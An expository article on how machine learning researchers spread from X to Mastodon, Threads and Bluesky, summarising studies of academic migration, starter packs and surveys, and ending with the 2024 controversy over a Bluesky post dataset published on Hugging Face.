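# The move of machine learning researchers from X to Bluesky and the splitting of research discussion

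## Research discussion on Twitter and the networks that followed

In the 2010s and early 2020s, researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, held much of their public conversation on Twitter. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, many of them opened accounts on other short-post networks, first Mastodon and later Threads and especially Bluesky. Much of the AI industry stayed on Twitter, which Musk renamed X in July 2023. Most researchers who tried a new network also kept their old account, a practice called multi-homing, so the community spread across several networks more than it moved from one to another. This matters to AI safety because alignment papers, which present research on making AI systems pursue intended goals or detecting when they do not, are of little use if only their authors' colleagues read them. They also need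 to reach researchers who make AI more capable, skeptics who doubt that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks, and people who write policy.

### What researchers used Twitter for

Shah, Singh and Singh (2021), in *TweeNLP*, collected 19,395 tweets from October 2017 to April 2021 that carried the hashtag of natural language processing, the part of machine learning that deals with text, or of one of its conferences. They trained a classifier to sort the tweets by topic. About a third (6,337) announced new papers, 2,382 concerned talks and seminars, 1,400 pointed to tutorials and reading, 972 were calls for papers and 681 advertised jobs. The remaining 7,623 fitted none of these categories. The classifier was right only 75% of the time on a small hand-labelled test set, so the shares are approximate. The count also misses every tweet without a hashtag, which probably excludes much of the arguing.

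Authors usually announced a paper in a thread, a chain of posts summarizing the work informally. Other researchers replied with questions and objections, which the author could answer in public. These discussions clustered around conferences. Around the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, Shah and colleagues counted 5,343 tweets mentioning a total of 251 papers.

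Machine learning researchers had a particular need for such a channel because their papers circulate as preprints, posted on the free archive arXiv before peer review. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that 1,934 of the 5,361 papers submitted to the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) were on arXiv before review ended. Just over half of those had gone up more than a month before the submission deadline, and a few had been online for two years.

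When the same study asked ICML reviewers whether they had already come across the preprints assigned to them, outside of reviewing, they said they had in 635 of 7,594 cases, or about 8%, even though the conference had picked them for their interest in the topic. The figure was 11% for papers from institutions in the top ten ranks and 7% for the rest. An author with a preprint therefore had something to gain from a post that people noticed, and an author without a famous employer perhaps had more to gain.

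Some accounts alerted researchers to new papers. *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied the two largest, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who shared links to new arXiv papers with large audiences between December 2018 and October 2023. Half of the papers appeared in their feeds within 24 hours of reaching arXiv, and 95% within a week. The study paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and venue, matched for similar topic and author standing. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched unshared papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

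It is harder to say how much of that gap the tweets caused. For the 939 pairs with public review scores, the shared papers had scored no better, which is evidence against the two accounts having simply picked stronger work. But review scores do not capture everything that makes a paper popular. If the curators were good at predicting what people would want to read, the same gap would appear even if their tweets had no effect. Weissburg and colleagues also cite randomized trials of promotion on social media, at least one of them in public health, that found no significant effect on citations. Still, it seems safe to say that a great many people first saw new papers through the two accounts.

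Some conferences restricted what authors could post about their papers on Twitter and other social media during review. Most of the large conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, and a popular thread about a paper can reveal who wrote it. ICML and NeurIPS, another of the field's top conferences, let authors post anyway. The computer vision conference CVPR imposed a "social media silence period" from 19 October 2021 to 2 March 2022 in its *Author Guidelines* (2021), on the grounds that promotion could also bias reviewers' technical judgement. ACL went further and barred authors from posting or discussing preprints that named them anywhere online from a month before the deadline until review was over. It later dropped the rule, and ACL Rolling Review, its reviewing service, now lets authors post and discuss such preprints at any time.

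### Four networks and a chronology

For researchers, the networks differ in who controls them, how posts reach readers, and whether users can take their followers with them when they leave.

| Network | Who runs it | How posts reach a reader | What happens to followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Elon Musk, through his AI company xAI | An algorithm ranks the default feed | They stay on X |
| Mastodon | Many separate groups and volunteers, each with their own server | In order of time, from accounts and hashtags the reader follows | They come along if the user moves to another Mastodon server |
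| Threads | Meta | An algorithm ranks the default feed | Newcomers can re-follow the people they follow on Instagram |
| Bluesky | Bluesky Social, a US benefit corporation | In order of time from followed accounts, or through custom feeds, which anyone can build and others can subscribe to | They stay with an account that moves to another host on the same open protocol |

The follower portability in the last column applies only within each system. Mastodon and Bluesky let people keep their followers when they moved within those systems, but nobody could bring followers over from Twitter, so a professor with ten thousand followers there started again at zero. Newcomers could, however, bring a list of people to follow. An undated blog post from the company Evolution AI, for instance, offered a file of Mastodon addresses, taken from a list of over 150 machine learning accounts on Twitter, that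 could be uploaded in one step. Bluesky later added a similar feature called starter packs, which are shareable lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once.

Musk completed the purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. The first wave of departures followed within days and went mainly to Mastodon, which had existed since 2016. About a month after the sale, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave people in AI a strong new reason to stay on Twitter. As Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) points out, the people who then found themselves in an AI race already knew one another there.

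Bluesky began in 2019 as a project inside Twitter. It opened by invitation only on 17 February 2023 and had about a million registered users by September. Meta launched Threads in early July 2023. That same month, Twitter limited how many posts a user could view and then changed its name to X. Bluesky stopped requiring invitations on 6 February 2024, when it had just over 3 million users.

Bluesky's later growth came in jumps, most of which followed events at X. Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X at the end of August 2024, and Bluesky gained over four million users in under two weeks. In October, X changed how blocking works and revised its terms to allow AI training on posts, and 1.2 million people joined Bluesky in two days. The biggest jump came after the US election of 5 November 2024, which Donald Trump won with Musk as his largest individual donor. Bluesky grew from 15 million users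 on 13 November to 20 million six days later.

Most of the people in these totals were not researchers, but some were. The Transmitter's *‘Huge influx’ of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky* reported an average of 179 neuroscience posts a day on Bluesky in one week after the election, up from 35 in October. Registrations are also a poor measure of use. Bluesky had more than 48 million accounts by December 2026, but its daily users had fallen from 2.5 million in March 2025 to 1.5 million that September. Threads is much larger, with 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026 compared with 125 million for X, according to Axios, which cited the analytics firm Similarweb.

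### Why the move to Mastodon faded

The move to Mastodon is the best-documented part of this history because academics from 50 disciplines added their names and Mastodon addresses to a public directory in late 2022. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) followed the 7,542 people listed at the start of November 2022, recording their profiles every week until October 2023. For the 3,131 who had also given a working Twitter name, the study looked up when they had last posted on Twitter.

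In November 2022, 7,505 of the academics posted on Mastodon at least once. By October 2023 the number had fallen to 2,398, or 32% of the November figure. In a typical month, 10% to 20% of those still active stopped posting. Activity recovered briefly once, in July 2023, when Twitter limited viewing and changed its name. Of the academics with a traceable Twitter account, 80% were still posting on it after 1 November 2023, about 10% had locked their accounts, 7% had stopped posting during 2023 and 3% had not posted since 2022.

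Wang and colleagues describe this as a return to Twitter, but their data are at least as consistent with most people never having left. The study had only the date of each person's latest tweet and counted anyone with a single post after the cutoff as active, so it cannot distinguish people who quit and came back from people who used both networks throughout. About 40% of the matched group were active on Twitter and had also spent at least seven months on Mastodon. Only 7% had spent that long on Mastodon and had either stopped tweeting or locked their Twitter accounts. "Failed" is fair if the aim was to replace Twitter, but as a second network Mastodon kept about a third of this group for a year. These were early and unusually willing movers who had signed a public list, and later arrivals may well have been less likely to stay.

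The study fitted a statistical model of how quickly people fell silent on Mastodon. People lasted longer if they gained more followers there early on, talked with people across many servers, or were on a server devoted to a field or topic. Those on such specialized servers fell silent at a rate 16% lower than others, after the model allowed for other differences. For example, most information security scholars gathered on one server of their own, and 41% of them belonged to the most persistent group, which was defined to hold about a quarter of the whole sample. People with more followers on Twitter gave up on Mastodon sooner, presumably because they had more to rebuild and more to go back to.

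People who left Twitter rebuilt their audiences slowly. Their follower counts rose sharply in the first weeks and then hardly changed, even if they posted all year. Disciplines also moved at different rates. One academic wrote on Twitter that "my humanities folks have largely migrated to mastodon" while the science and public health accounts had stayed. Researchers who worked across these fields lost access to much of the discussion if they left.

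Wang and colleagues also blame Mastodon's design. Newcomers had to choose a server before doing anything else. On many servers, search covered only hashtags and profiles. Mastodon didn't recommend posts to strangers, and moderation varied between servers. This explanation is plausible and matches users' complaints. But the researchers followed only one network and had no easier one to compare it with, so it is unclear how much the design added to the simpler problem that readers were still on Twitter.

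### Machine learning on Mastodon and Threads

The directory used in that study had no section for machine learning, and its closest entry was medical AI, with 23 people. Some of the academics used servers devoted to AI, but none of those servers had more than 100 of them. The study's percentages therefore describe academics in general, and the evidence on machine learning comes from the servers themselves.

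The largest of these appears to be Sigmoid Social. The Gradient, a volunteer-run non-profit founded in 2017 by students and researchers at Stanford's AI laboratory, opened it on 4 November 2022, a week after the sale of Twitter. It still runs, and on 20 November 2026 the server directory mastodon.help listed 12,286 users, of whom 449 had been active in the past month and 1,789 in the past six months. An earlier count on sigmoid.social gave 598 active users. These numbers overstate the research community there, because the server welcomes anyone interested in AI. Only one of its most used hashtags that week, "aiethics", was about AI, and the others included "nintendo", "podcast" and "elonmusk".

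ELLIS, a European network of machine learning laboratories, started its own server on 1 December 2022, but it stayed small. When mastodon.help last reached it, on 18 September 2024, it had 96 users, 13 of whom had been active that month. It is unclear whether the volunteers who ran the server formally closed it.

Smaller groups settled elsewhere on Mastodon. Fedi.Directory's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists Timnit Gebru, founder of the DAIR Institute for AI ethics research, on the institute's own server. Fedidevs' *351 awesome Machine Learning accounts on Mastodon* overstates the field's presence there. One account near the top belongs to a climate scientist, and another, belonging to a Georgia Tech professor with 8,224 followers, had not posted for five months when the directory recorded it. A field can stay together on Mastodon when most of its people pick the same server, as happened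 in information security. Machine learning servers started just as early, but those with available figures have very few active users left.

Threads, by contrast, had a huge public but few visible signs of a research community. Its best-known machine learning user is probably Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research laboratory and later became the company's chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he announced on Threads that he was leaving Meta, a departure Engadget covered in *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. But Meta owns Threads, so his use of it is weak evidence that other researchers used it. Academics in general seem to have had little interest in it. When Wang and colleagues searched the Twitter profiles of their 3,131 early Mastodon users for mentions of other networks, they found 626 that mentioned Mastodon, 308 that mentioned Bluesky and 69 that mentioned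 Threads.

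## How many academics moved to Bluesky and how the move spread

The best count of academics on Bluesky comes from *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched Bluesky for 276,431 academics who had Twitter accounts and found that 18% had opened an account there. They call this a transition, but that word and the title are a little misleading, since most of these people kept their X accounts. The study covers all disciplines and does not separate machine learning from the rest of computer science. It also changed considerably between the July 2025 version and the February 2026 revision, and some of the changes affect how reliable its findings are.

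### Finding the same person on two networks

The academics came from an existing dataset that links Twitter accounts to publication records. It mostly contains established academics who publish regularly, so it probably includes few students or people in company laboratories. For each person, the researchers had a name, profile text, follower network and a tweet archive from January 2023.

The study searched for each academic among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. Checking every possible pair would have required nearly five trillion comparisons, so the study first drew up a shortlist for each academic. One search looked for similar display names, another for similar handles, and a third used a language model to find accounts whose names and profile texts were close in meaning. Each search returned its ten best candidates. A second, small language model, trained on pairs that people had checked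 by hand, then judged whether each candidate was the same person.

In tests, the shortlist included the right account 87% of the time, and the second model identified 93% of the true matches it was given, so the two steps together find about four in five of the academics on Bluesky. The method also makes some false matches, which seem to roughly offset the accounts it misses. When the researchers picked 1,500 academics at random and searched for them by hand, they confirmed 267 on Bluesky, or 17.8%, almost exactly the rate from the automatic search.

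The list of Bluesky accounts was probably incomplete. The study dates it to December 2024, but Bluesky had passed 16.7 million accounts soon after mid-November, and *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2025) counted 25 million at the end of December. Academics who joined late in the rush after the US election may be missing, so 18% is more likely too low than too high.

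### Who opened an account

Many of the 276,431 people had stopped using Twitter long before. Among those who had been active there at all since the start of 2024, 27% opened a Bluesky account. This is a better measure of how much of the current discussion was represented on Bluesky.

In engineering and computer science, which the study groups together, the rate was 15.7%. Medicine and health had the lowest rate (13.3%), followed by the physical sciences (14.6%). The social sciences reached 26.8% and the arts and humanities 31.3%. These rates include dormant accounts. If engineering and computer science followed the overall pattern, about 24% of their recently active academics opened a Bluesky account.

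These percentages all cover academics on Twitter, who are unusual in technical fields. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) matched over 5.2% of sociologists to a Twitter account, but only about 0.19% of engineers. Some of that gap may come from the matching, but the engineers in such datasets are still few and self-selected. Machine learning researchers, who used Twitter to announce their work, may not resemble them much.

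Engineering and computer science also differed from each other, which the combined rate doesn't show. Quelle and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for country, gender, race and activity on Twitter. Academics in engineering were 2.6 percentage points less likely to open an account than those in the reference field. For computer science the gap was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The arts and humanities were still 6.6 points above the reference field, so who works in them and where explained only part of their lead. Country mattered more than most fields did. Academics in Germany were 10 points more likely to open an account than those in the reference country, and academics in India were 4 points less likely.

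Academics who had used Twitter heavily were more likely to open a Bluesky account than light users, while publications and citations predicted little about who joined. The pattern was clearest in the year when newcomers needed an invitation. Academics who joined that year had 59% more Twitter followers than those who joined later and had posted 62% more, although they had 13% fewer citations.

### Academics who posted about AI

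The researchers also checked whether academics who had tweeted about any of 14 political, economic and technological topics were more likely to open a Bluesky account. A single tweet containing a word from a topic's list counted as a mention. The list for AI included "AI", "machine learning", "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI". Academics who had mentioned AI were 4.7 percentage points more likely to open an account than others in the same field with similar posting habits. The difference was the same for affirmative action and larger only for Twitter itself, at 5.2 points. It was 1.2 points for Musk, and there was no difference for Trump.

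This is consistent with the low rate in engineering and computer science, because the topic model compares people within fields, and a field can have a low overall rate even if mentioning AI goes with a higher rate inside every field. A historian or a doctor who had tweeted about AI was more likely to join Bluesky than a colleague who had not. The comparison is of little use for computer science, where presumably almost everyone had mentioned AI at some point. The rate in computer science was also not really low once the regression controlled for the characteristics of the people in it.

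The AI result suggests that academics who talked about AI were not avoiding Bluesky up to the end of 2024, but it doesn't show much more than that. A mention of AI could be enthusiastic, worried or mocking, or could simply come from someone who posts about many things. The study included hobbies as a check. Mentions of crafts went with a 2.2-point increase and mentions of cooking with a 1.7-point increase, so posting about many things might explain a point or two of the 4.7-point increase for AI. The ranking of topics also differs between versions of the study. In the July 2025 version, the strongest topics were abortion rights, the governance of Twitter and economic inequality, and AI was not among them.

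### Five surges and a steady trickle

Quelle and colleagues looked for days when at least 150 academics opened accounts and the number was far above the previous month's average. They found five such episodes.

| Event | Dates | Academics who opened an account | Share of all who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter limits how many posts people can view | 1–3 July 2023 | 473 | 1.0% |
| X says it may charge all users a monthly fee | 19–20 September 2023 | 1,016 | 2.0% |
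| Bluesky drops invitations | 6–7 February 2024 | 417 | 0.8% |
| Brazil suspends X | 31 August 2024 | 153 | 0.3% |
| Aftermath of the US election | 6–14 November 2024 | 6,077 | 12.2% |

The possible fee brought in more academics than Bluesky's opening to the public did. But all five episodes together brought in only 16% of the accounts. The other 84% joined a few dozen at a time, on days with no news event to explain it. One explanation is that academics joined because other academics had.

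### Separating influence from similarity

Academics tended to join Bluesky soon after the people they were connected to, but this does not prove that those people influenced them. Two political scientists who follow each other probably read the same news and dislike the same things about X, so they might join in the same week even if neither noticed the other's move. The tendency of similar people to be connected, called homophily, can make independent decisions look like influence. The study tried to separate homophily from influence in two ways.

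The first used Brazil's suspension of X, which gave Brazilian academics a sudden reason to move. An academic in Germany could still use X, but if they followed several Brazilians, some of the people in their feed were now leaving for Bluesky. Brazil's Supreme Court had chosen the date, and its decision was unrelated to the German academic's opinion of X.

The researchers tracked 239,917 academics outside Brazil who had not yet joined Bluesky, from two weeks before the ruling until 30 days after it. They divided the academics into those who followed no Brazilians, one to three, or at least four. They compared each person before and after the ruling, which removed the effect of permanent differences between people. Academics who followed at least four Brazilians became over 7% more likely to join than those who followed none, and about two-thirds of the increase came in the first week.

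This effect is modest, but similarity alone does not easily explain it. The comparison would still be misleading if people with Brazilian contacts cared more about the dispute and reacted to the news from Brazil rather than to their contacts' moves. The results for academics whom Brazilians followed are also somewhat uncertain because their rate was already rising slightly before the ruling, so the researchers treat those estimates as upper limits.

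The second approach covered the whole period. For each day, the researchers paired each academic who had a contact that had recently joined Bluesky with someone who had no such contact but, a week earlier, had looked equally likely to have one. They estimated this likelihood from 225 characteristics, including country, field, topics, Twitter activity, and how many of the person's contacts were already on Bluesky. Then they counted how many people in each group opened a Bluesky account.

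An academic whose contact had joined the day before was more than twice as likely to join as their matched counterpart. The effect was strongest when the two people followed each other, and it had mostly faded after a week. As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled the contacts' moves across the network, and the effect almost disappeared.

By a rough calculation from the study's totals, about 3 in 10,000 of the academics not yet on Bluesky joined on an average day. A contact's move roughly doubled this rate, to 6 or 7 in 10,000, for a day or so. These small increases added up because academics follow hundreds of people, many of whom eventually moved.

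The matching also shows that the raw pattern overstated the influence of contacts. With one recently moved contact, similarity explained 62% of the apparent effect, and with more than three it explained up to 93%. Among academics who joined after a contact had, the study attributes 55.8% of the moves to influence and 44.2% to homophily. The homophily figure comes from the matched group, where about 44 people joined without a contact's move for every 100 counterparts who joined after one. It therefore includes everyone who would have joined anyway, whatever their reason.

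Even the 55.8% estimate may be too high, because the researchers could match people only on what they could observe. Two academics who share a corridor or a group chat may have heard the same argument for joining at the same time. The estimate could also be too low, because influence through those channels may have reached people in the comparison group. Quelle and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In the July 2025 version, they reported that the accounts an academic follows had about ten times as much influence as the academic's followers. In the revision, the accounts an academic follows still matter more in most comparisons, but they no longer report a tenfold gap.

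### How many contacts it took

If contacts do influence each other, they can do so in two ways. In simple contagion, each contact who joins Bluesky gives a person another independent chance of joining. If each contact's move leads the person to join with probability β, then the probability with m contacts on Bluesky is 1 − (1 − β)^m. The study's simulations used an average β of 0.089, which gives a probability of 8.9% with one contact, 17% with two and 37% with five. These numbers illustrate the shape of the curve and are much higher than the real daily rates.

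In complex contagion, a person joins only after enough of their contacts have. The average threshold in the simulations was 14.6% of the people someone follows. At that threshold, an academic who followed 100 colleagues would join only after 15 of them had moved. Simple contagion can start from one enthusiast in a department, but complex contagion stalls unless a whole cluster moves at about the same time.

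Nobody can directly observe which process led a particular person to join, so the researchers simulated 100 migrations through the real Twitter follower network, where they knew the cause of every move. They trained a classifier to predict the cause from circumstances such as the number and share of contacts who had already moved, how long ago those contacts had moved, and how recently an outside shock had occurred. They then applied it to 49,510 real moves. It attributed 63.6% to simple contagion, 31.8% to outside shocks, 3.6% to complex contagion and 1.1% to spontaneous decisions. The share for shocks is about twice the 16% of accounts from the days in the table because, in the model, the effect of an event can last for weeks.

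These percentages are uncertain. On simulated moves, the classifier scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it mislabelled a fair number even when the data matched its makers' assumptions exactly. The July 2025 version gave nearly the same share for simple contagion, 66.7%, but only 16% for shocks. The classifier also has no category for homophily. Someone who joined for private reasons after several contacts had joined would look like a case of simple contagion, so 63.6% is not the share of academics who joined because of a contact.

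Under simple contagion, people with many connections should join early because they have more contacts who might move. The study found some independent support for this in a negative correlation (−0.21) between the number of connections and the order of joining. But well-connected people also found it easier to get invitations in 2023, which would produce the same pattern. The low figure for complex contagion seems the most reliable part of the result. If academics had mostly waited for a critical mass, it is hard to see how a contact's move could have raised the chance of joining the next day and then stopped mattering within a week.

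Academics with a small presence on Twitter appeared more likely to move after a shock, such as an election, or through complex contagion, in which people move after several of their contacts have. Among the quarter with the smallest presence, the classifier attributed 42% of moves to shocks and 10% to complex contagion, compared with 25% and 1% among the quarter with the largest.

### Why opening a second account spreads so easily

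Theories of how behaviour spreads predict that people will wait for others before doing something risky, and an academic who leaves a social network alone risks losing an audience. On this view, complex contagion, in which people move only after several of their contacts have, should have been common. Quelle and colleagues explain its rarity by multi-homing, the use of both platforms at once. Opening a Bluesky account takes a few minutes and does not require giving up anything on X, so one colleague's move is enough to suggest that Bluesky might be worth trying.

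This is convincing, but only for what the researchers measured, which was opening an account. That step takes little effort, and they found that it spread the way low-effort steps do. They did not model how the harder step spread, which is to stop using X or to make Bluesky the main place for work. That step may well have required many colleagues to move too. Kelsey Nemec, a neuroscience researcher at Seattle Children's Hospital, told The Transmitter that she had stayed on X because anyone in her field who was absent from it missed things. She felt she could leave without harming her career only when a large part of the field moved after the election. Angeline Dukes of the University of Minnesota planned to post on both networks so as not to exclude people who stayed.

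### What happens to a thousand accounts

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 engineering and computer science academics who were on Twitter, 157 would open a Bluesky account at the study's rate of 15.7%, and 843 would not. The study gives deletion rates only for all fields together. By early 2025, 18.6% of the academics who had joined Bluesky no longer had an X account, compared with 11.5% of those who had not joined. If those rates hold for this group, about 29 of the 157 who joined Bluesky and 97 of the 843 who did not would no longer have an X account.

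| | Still has an X account | X account gone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a Bluesky account | 128 | 29 | 157 |
| Did not open one | 746 | 97 | 843 |
| Total | 874 | 126 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 people, 29 deleted their X accounts and joined Bluesky, while 128 have accounts on both. Most of the people who deleted X never opened a Bluesky account. They may have gone to Mastodon or LinkedIn, given up on social media, or lost an account they had not used for years. People who joined Bluesky were more likely to delete X, but the excess is small. If the 157 people on Bluesky had deleted their X accounts at the same rate as everyone else, 18 would have done so instead of 29.

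"Exodus" therefore describes the account data poorly. According to the revised study, heavy users "are not abandoning Twitter for Bluesky" but hedging.

However, academics who kept their X accounts did not necessarily use them. Of the academics who had joined Bluesky and still had an X account, the study classes 82% as active on X, compared with only 69% of those who had not joined. At those rates, about 257 of the 874 surviving accounts in the example would be inactive, which is more than the number of people who joined Bluesky. Some of these accounts probably went inactive long ago, since many academics open an account and soon forget it. The threshold for "active" also seems low. The study describes its measure of activity as the change in a person's post count between 2022 and 2025, so someone who posted throughout 2023 and stopped the day after the 2024 election could still count as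 active.

The snapshot also dates from only a few months after the biggest wave, when many people had just joined Bluesky and had not decided what to do with X.

### Reconnecting and starter packs

Not everyone who opens an account uses it, and Bluesky later lost many of its daily users. Wang and colleagues showed that the earlier move to Mastodon had faded within a year. The people who stayed on Bluesky seem to be those who quickly found their old contacts again.

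For each of 37,022 academics, Quelle and colleagues identified the people the academic had followed on Twitter who were already on Bluesky, then calculated what share of them the academic followed on their first day there. A share 10 percentage points higher, such as following 15 of 50 former contacts instead of 10, was associated with 12.6% more active days, a 16% longer stay and 9.6% more posts. The researchers compared only people who had joined in the same month, and they excluded first-day activity from these outcomes to avoid counting it twice.

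Still, academics who look up old colleagues when they join are probably keener than those who follow only a few people, and keen people stay longer anyway, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference the contacts made. They probably made some, since a feed without familiar names gives people little reason to come back. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2023) found that only about 30% of the Twitter links among about 75,000 people who had moved to Mastodon also existed there.

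Bluesky's main answer to this problem was the starter pack, introduced in June 2024. Neuroscientists made packs for many of their subfields, and Kevin Mitchell of Trinity College Dublin told The Transmitter that they had been "brilliant" for quickly building small communities. Bluesky does not record when someone uses a pack, so Balduf and colleagues inferred it from the bursts of follows that clicking "follow all" leaves in the public data, which they matched to the members of particular packs. On peak days, packs produced up to 43% of all new follows. By the end of 2024, they had produced about 20% of all follow links, although only around 60,000 people had signed up through one.

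In the four weeks after being added to a starter pack, accounts gained 85% more new followers than accounts outside packs with similar ages, audiences and posting records on Bluesky. Part of this difference must be due to fame, which the data did not capture. A well-known professor who joined last week has the same record on Bluesky as any other newcomer, but is much more likely to be added to a pack and would have gained followers without it. Accounts that were already popular also appeared in more packs, so packs probably widened the gap between well-known researchers and everyone else.

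Balduf and colleagues also conclude that starter packs strengthen existing communities but do little to link separate ones. When they removed all the links that packs had created, the network's connectedness hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because over a billion other links remained, and a network that dense will stay connected almost regardless.

In *Who Belongs Together?*, published in September 2026, Adleyba and Varol examined 2,718 packs with about 145,000 members. They included only packs through which at least five people had joined, about 1% of those they collected, so the results describe successful packs. They turned each member's posts into a numerical summary of meaning and compared the summaries. In technology and software, the category that includes AI and machine learning, they compared members of a pack with accounts from the category's other packs. The member was the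 closer match to the rest of the pack 82% of the time. Members of the same pack also followed each other back more often than they followed back outsiders.

Adleyba and Varol found that in the typical pack, people who followed at least five members followed only about 21% of the full list. That would be about 12 people in a pack of the median size, 59 accounts. Someone who follows a dozen people in a subfield may have missed more than 40 others whom a colleague considers part of it. The study did not test whether people who used packs stayed on Bluesky longer, which remains the obvious gap between research on packs and research on reconnecting.

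Starter packs also tend to gather people who already talk alike. Kumar, Swaminathan Xavier Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground*, compared the vocabulary of 191,648 pairs of Bluesky users. Users who shared a pack were about twice as similar in vocabulary as users who shared none but were equally close in the follower network. The similarity grew with the number of packs they shared, especially if the packs covered different topics. A newcomer who starts with a pack of alignment researchers will therefore quickly fill their feed with people in that field, and will have to find skeptics some other way.

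### What scientists said about their own move

Surveys show a much larger move away from X than the account data do. Shiffman and Wester (2025), in *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*, surveyed 813 scientists, science educators and science communicators. They found that 39.9% had deleted their X account, 48.0% still had an account but used it much less or not at all, and 11.4% still used X actively. The deletion rate is more than twice the 18.6% that Quelle and colleagues found among academics who had joined Bluesky.

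Much of the difference comes from how the survey found its respondents. Only people who had used Twitter and now used Bluesky could take part, so it excluded everyone who had stayed on X alone and everyone who had tried Bluesky and gone back. The link spread mainly through the accounts of David Shiffman, one of the most followed scientists on both networks, and other popular accounts that shared it. Shiffman had publicly advised scientists to leave X, and people who agreed were more likely to see the survey and presumably more likely to spend ten minutes on it. The title's claim about "scientists" is much too broad for such a sample.

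In a January 2025 reader poll by the journal Nature, 70% of more than 5,300 self-described scientists said they did not use X, according to Boing Boing's *scientists are flocking to bluesky because of fewer nazis* (2025). A weakness of the poll is that anyone could answer, and people with a grievance against X had the most reason to do so.

Nearly half of the survey's respondents had kept an X account that they barely used. In Quelle and colleagues' data, these people would appear as having stayed on X, and many would count as active. So the account data probably understate how far academics on Bluesky had withdrawn from X by early 2025, while the survey overstates it.

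The survey results also fit the idea that joining Bluesky and switching to it were separate decisions. About 48% of respondents who gave a joining date had joined in 2023, but only 22% of those who dated their switch said they had begun using Bluesky more than X that year. In 2024, 74.5% switched, including almost 30% in November alone. Many must have had both accounts for months before one event and the presence of many colleagues led them to switch. When respondents explained in their own words why they had tried Bluesky, the most common answer, from 43.5%, was that someone in the scientific community had invited them or that the community was moving there, while 30% mentioned dislike of Musk. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, but these answers are consistent with contacts mattering as much as the matched comparisons suggest.

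About 40% of the respondents worked in ecology, biology or environmental science, and 57% were from the United States. The questionnaire had no category for computer science and grouped engineers under "other", so the results provide almost no information about machine learning researchers.

### What is known about machine learning researchers

No census of machine learning researchers on X and Bluesky seems to exist. The large studies each put them in a wider category, such as "engineering and computer science" or "technology and software". Greenwood and Garg (2026) note in *Paper Skygest* that research communities have adopted Bluesky to very different degrees, but give no counts. Their Bluesky feed, which shows people posts about papers from accounts they follow, attracted about 1,000 users a day from all disciplines. Quelle and colleagues searched Bluesky for roughly 300,000 academics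 who were on Twitter and found about 50,000 of them, though Greenwood and Garg cite the study as having identified over 300,000 academics on Bluesky.

A reasonable guess is that 16% to 27% of machine learning researchers at universities had a Bluesky account by the end of 2024. The lower figure is the raw rate for engineering and computer science, and the upper is the rate for recently active academics in all fields. The true share could be higher, since academics who had mentioned AI were more likely to join. The data do not support a guess for researchers at AI companies, because the dataset covers established academics and contains few of them. Company researchers also had reasons to stay on X that, for example, ecology professors did not.

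## Hostility to AI on Bluesky and its effect on researchers

Academics who had tweeted about AI were more likely than other academics to join Bluesky by the end of 2024, but many of the people they met there intensely disliked AI. This became obvious in a dispute that began on 26 November 2024, during the rush to Bluesky after the US election. The dispute started with an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online and whose staff were among the more visible AI people on Bluesky.

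### One million posts

Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts for machine learning research. He had collected them from the firehose, a public stream of all activity on the network. According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024), each post came with its author's account identifier.

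Hundreds of people replied in anger. Eugene Yan, in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, describes death threats, accusations of theft and calls for legal action. Within 12 hours van Strien took the data down and apologized, writing that his approach had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

Other people then published larger datasets, some to taunt the objectors, and within about a week Hugging Face hosted far more Bluesky posts than van Strien had uploaded. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* lists datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, and counts at least six more. The creator of the largest wrote an imaginary dialogue mocking anyone who complained. Bluesky suspended and later restored the account of the developer who released the two-million-post dataset.

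### Consent and public data

A long Hugging Face thread, *Discussion about dataset removal*, contains most of the arguments. The user who opened it, tobiasdrundridge, set legal questions aside and objected to being "treated like a resource". Others thought a dataset should include only people who had opted in. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* reports that many users had left X because it trained AI on their posts, and were aghast to learn that outsiders could do the same with their posts on Bluesky. Bluesky had said that month that it had no intention of training generative AI on users' content, but this statement applied only to the company itself.

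The identifiers made matters worse because they let anyone look up what a particular person had written. Users who deleted a post on Bluesky also could not delete the copies. Yan noticed that some critics posted adult material and suggests that this was what worried them. Neil Brown, a lawyer whom 404 Media consulted about the two-million set, said European data protection law might apply, depending on how the data were processed and where the people involved were. But he rejected the idea that posting in public makes people "fair game".

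The defenders pointed out that Bluesky is public by design. Anyone can record the firehose in a few hours, and they assumed that companies were already doing so in private. An open dataset would at least let small research groups use the same material, for example to build better feeds or study how well people describe images for blind readers. One participant compared the dataset to an archive of published writing. Van Strien had ruled out some uses, including automated posting, impersonation and extracting personal information. A million short posts are also very little text for training a large language model.

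The defenders were right that Bluesky's design allows posts to be collected, as the larger datasets soon proved. But most objectors accepted this and thought people should ask first. Van Strien's limits on use also did not address the main complaint, since his project page listed training language models among the intended uses.

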